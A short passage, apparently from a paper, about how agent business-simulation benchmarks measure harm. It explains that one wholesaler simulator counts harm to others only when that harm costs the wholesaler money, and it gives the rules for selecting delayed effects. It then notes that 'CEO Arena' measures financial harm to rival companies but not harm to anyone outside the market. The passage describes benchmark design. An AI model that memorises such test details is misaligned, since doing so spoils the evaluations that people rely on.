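The simulator also includes harm to others only when it costs the wholesaler money, because of how the delayed effects were chosen. The researchers considered 42 candidate tasks and kept a delayed effect only if ignoring it cost at least 0.25% of normal revenue in at least four of the six businesses.

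*CEO Arena* (2026) partly measures such effects. It runs eight competing companies for 500 simulated days, then replaces one agent with a reference policy and measures how much each rival gains or loses. This measures financial harm to competitors, but not harm to anyone outside the market.
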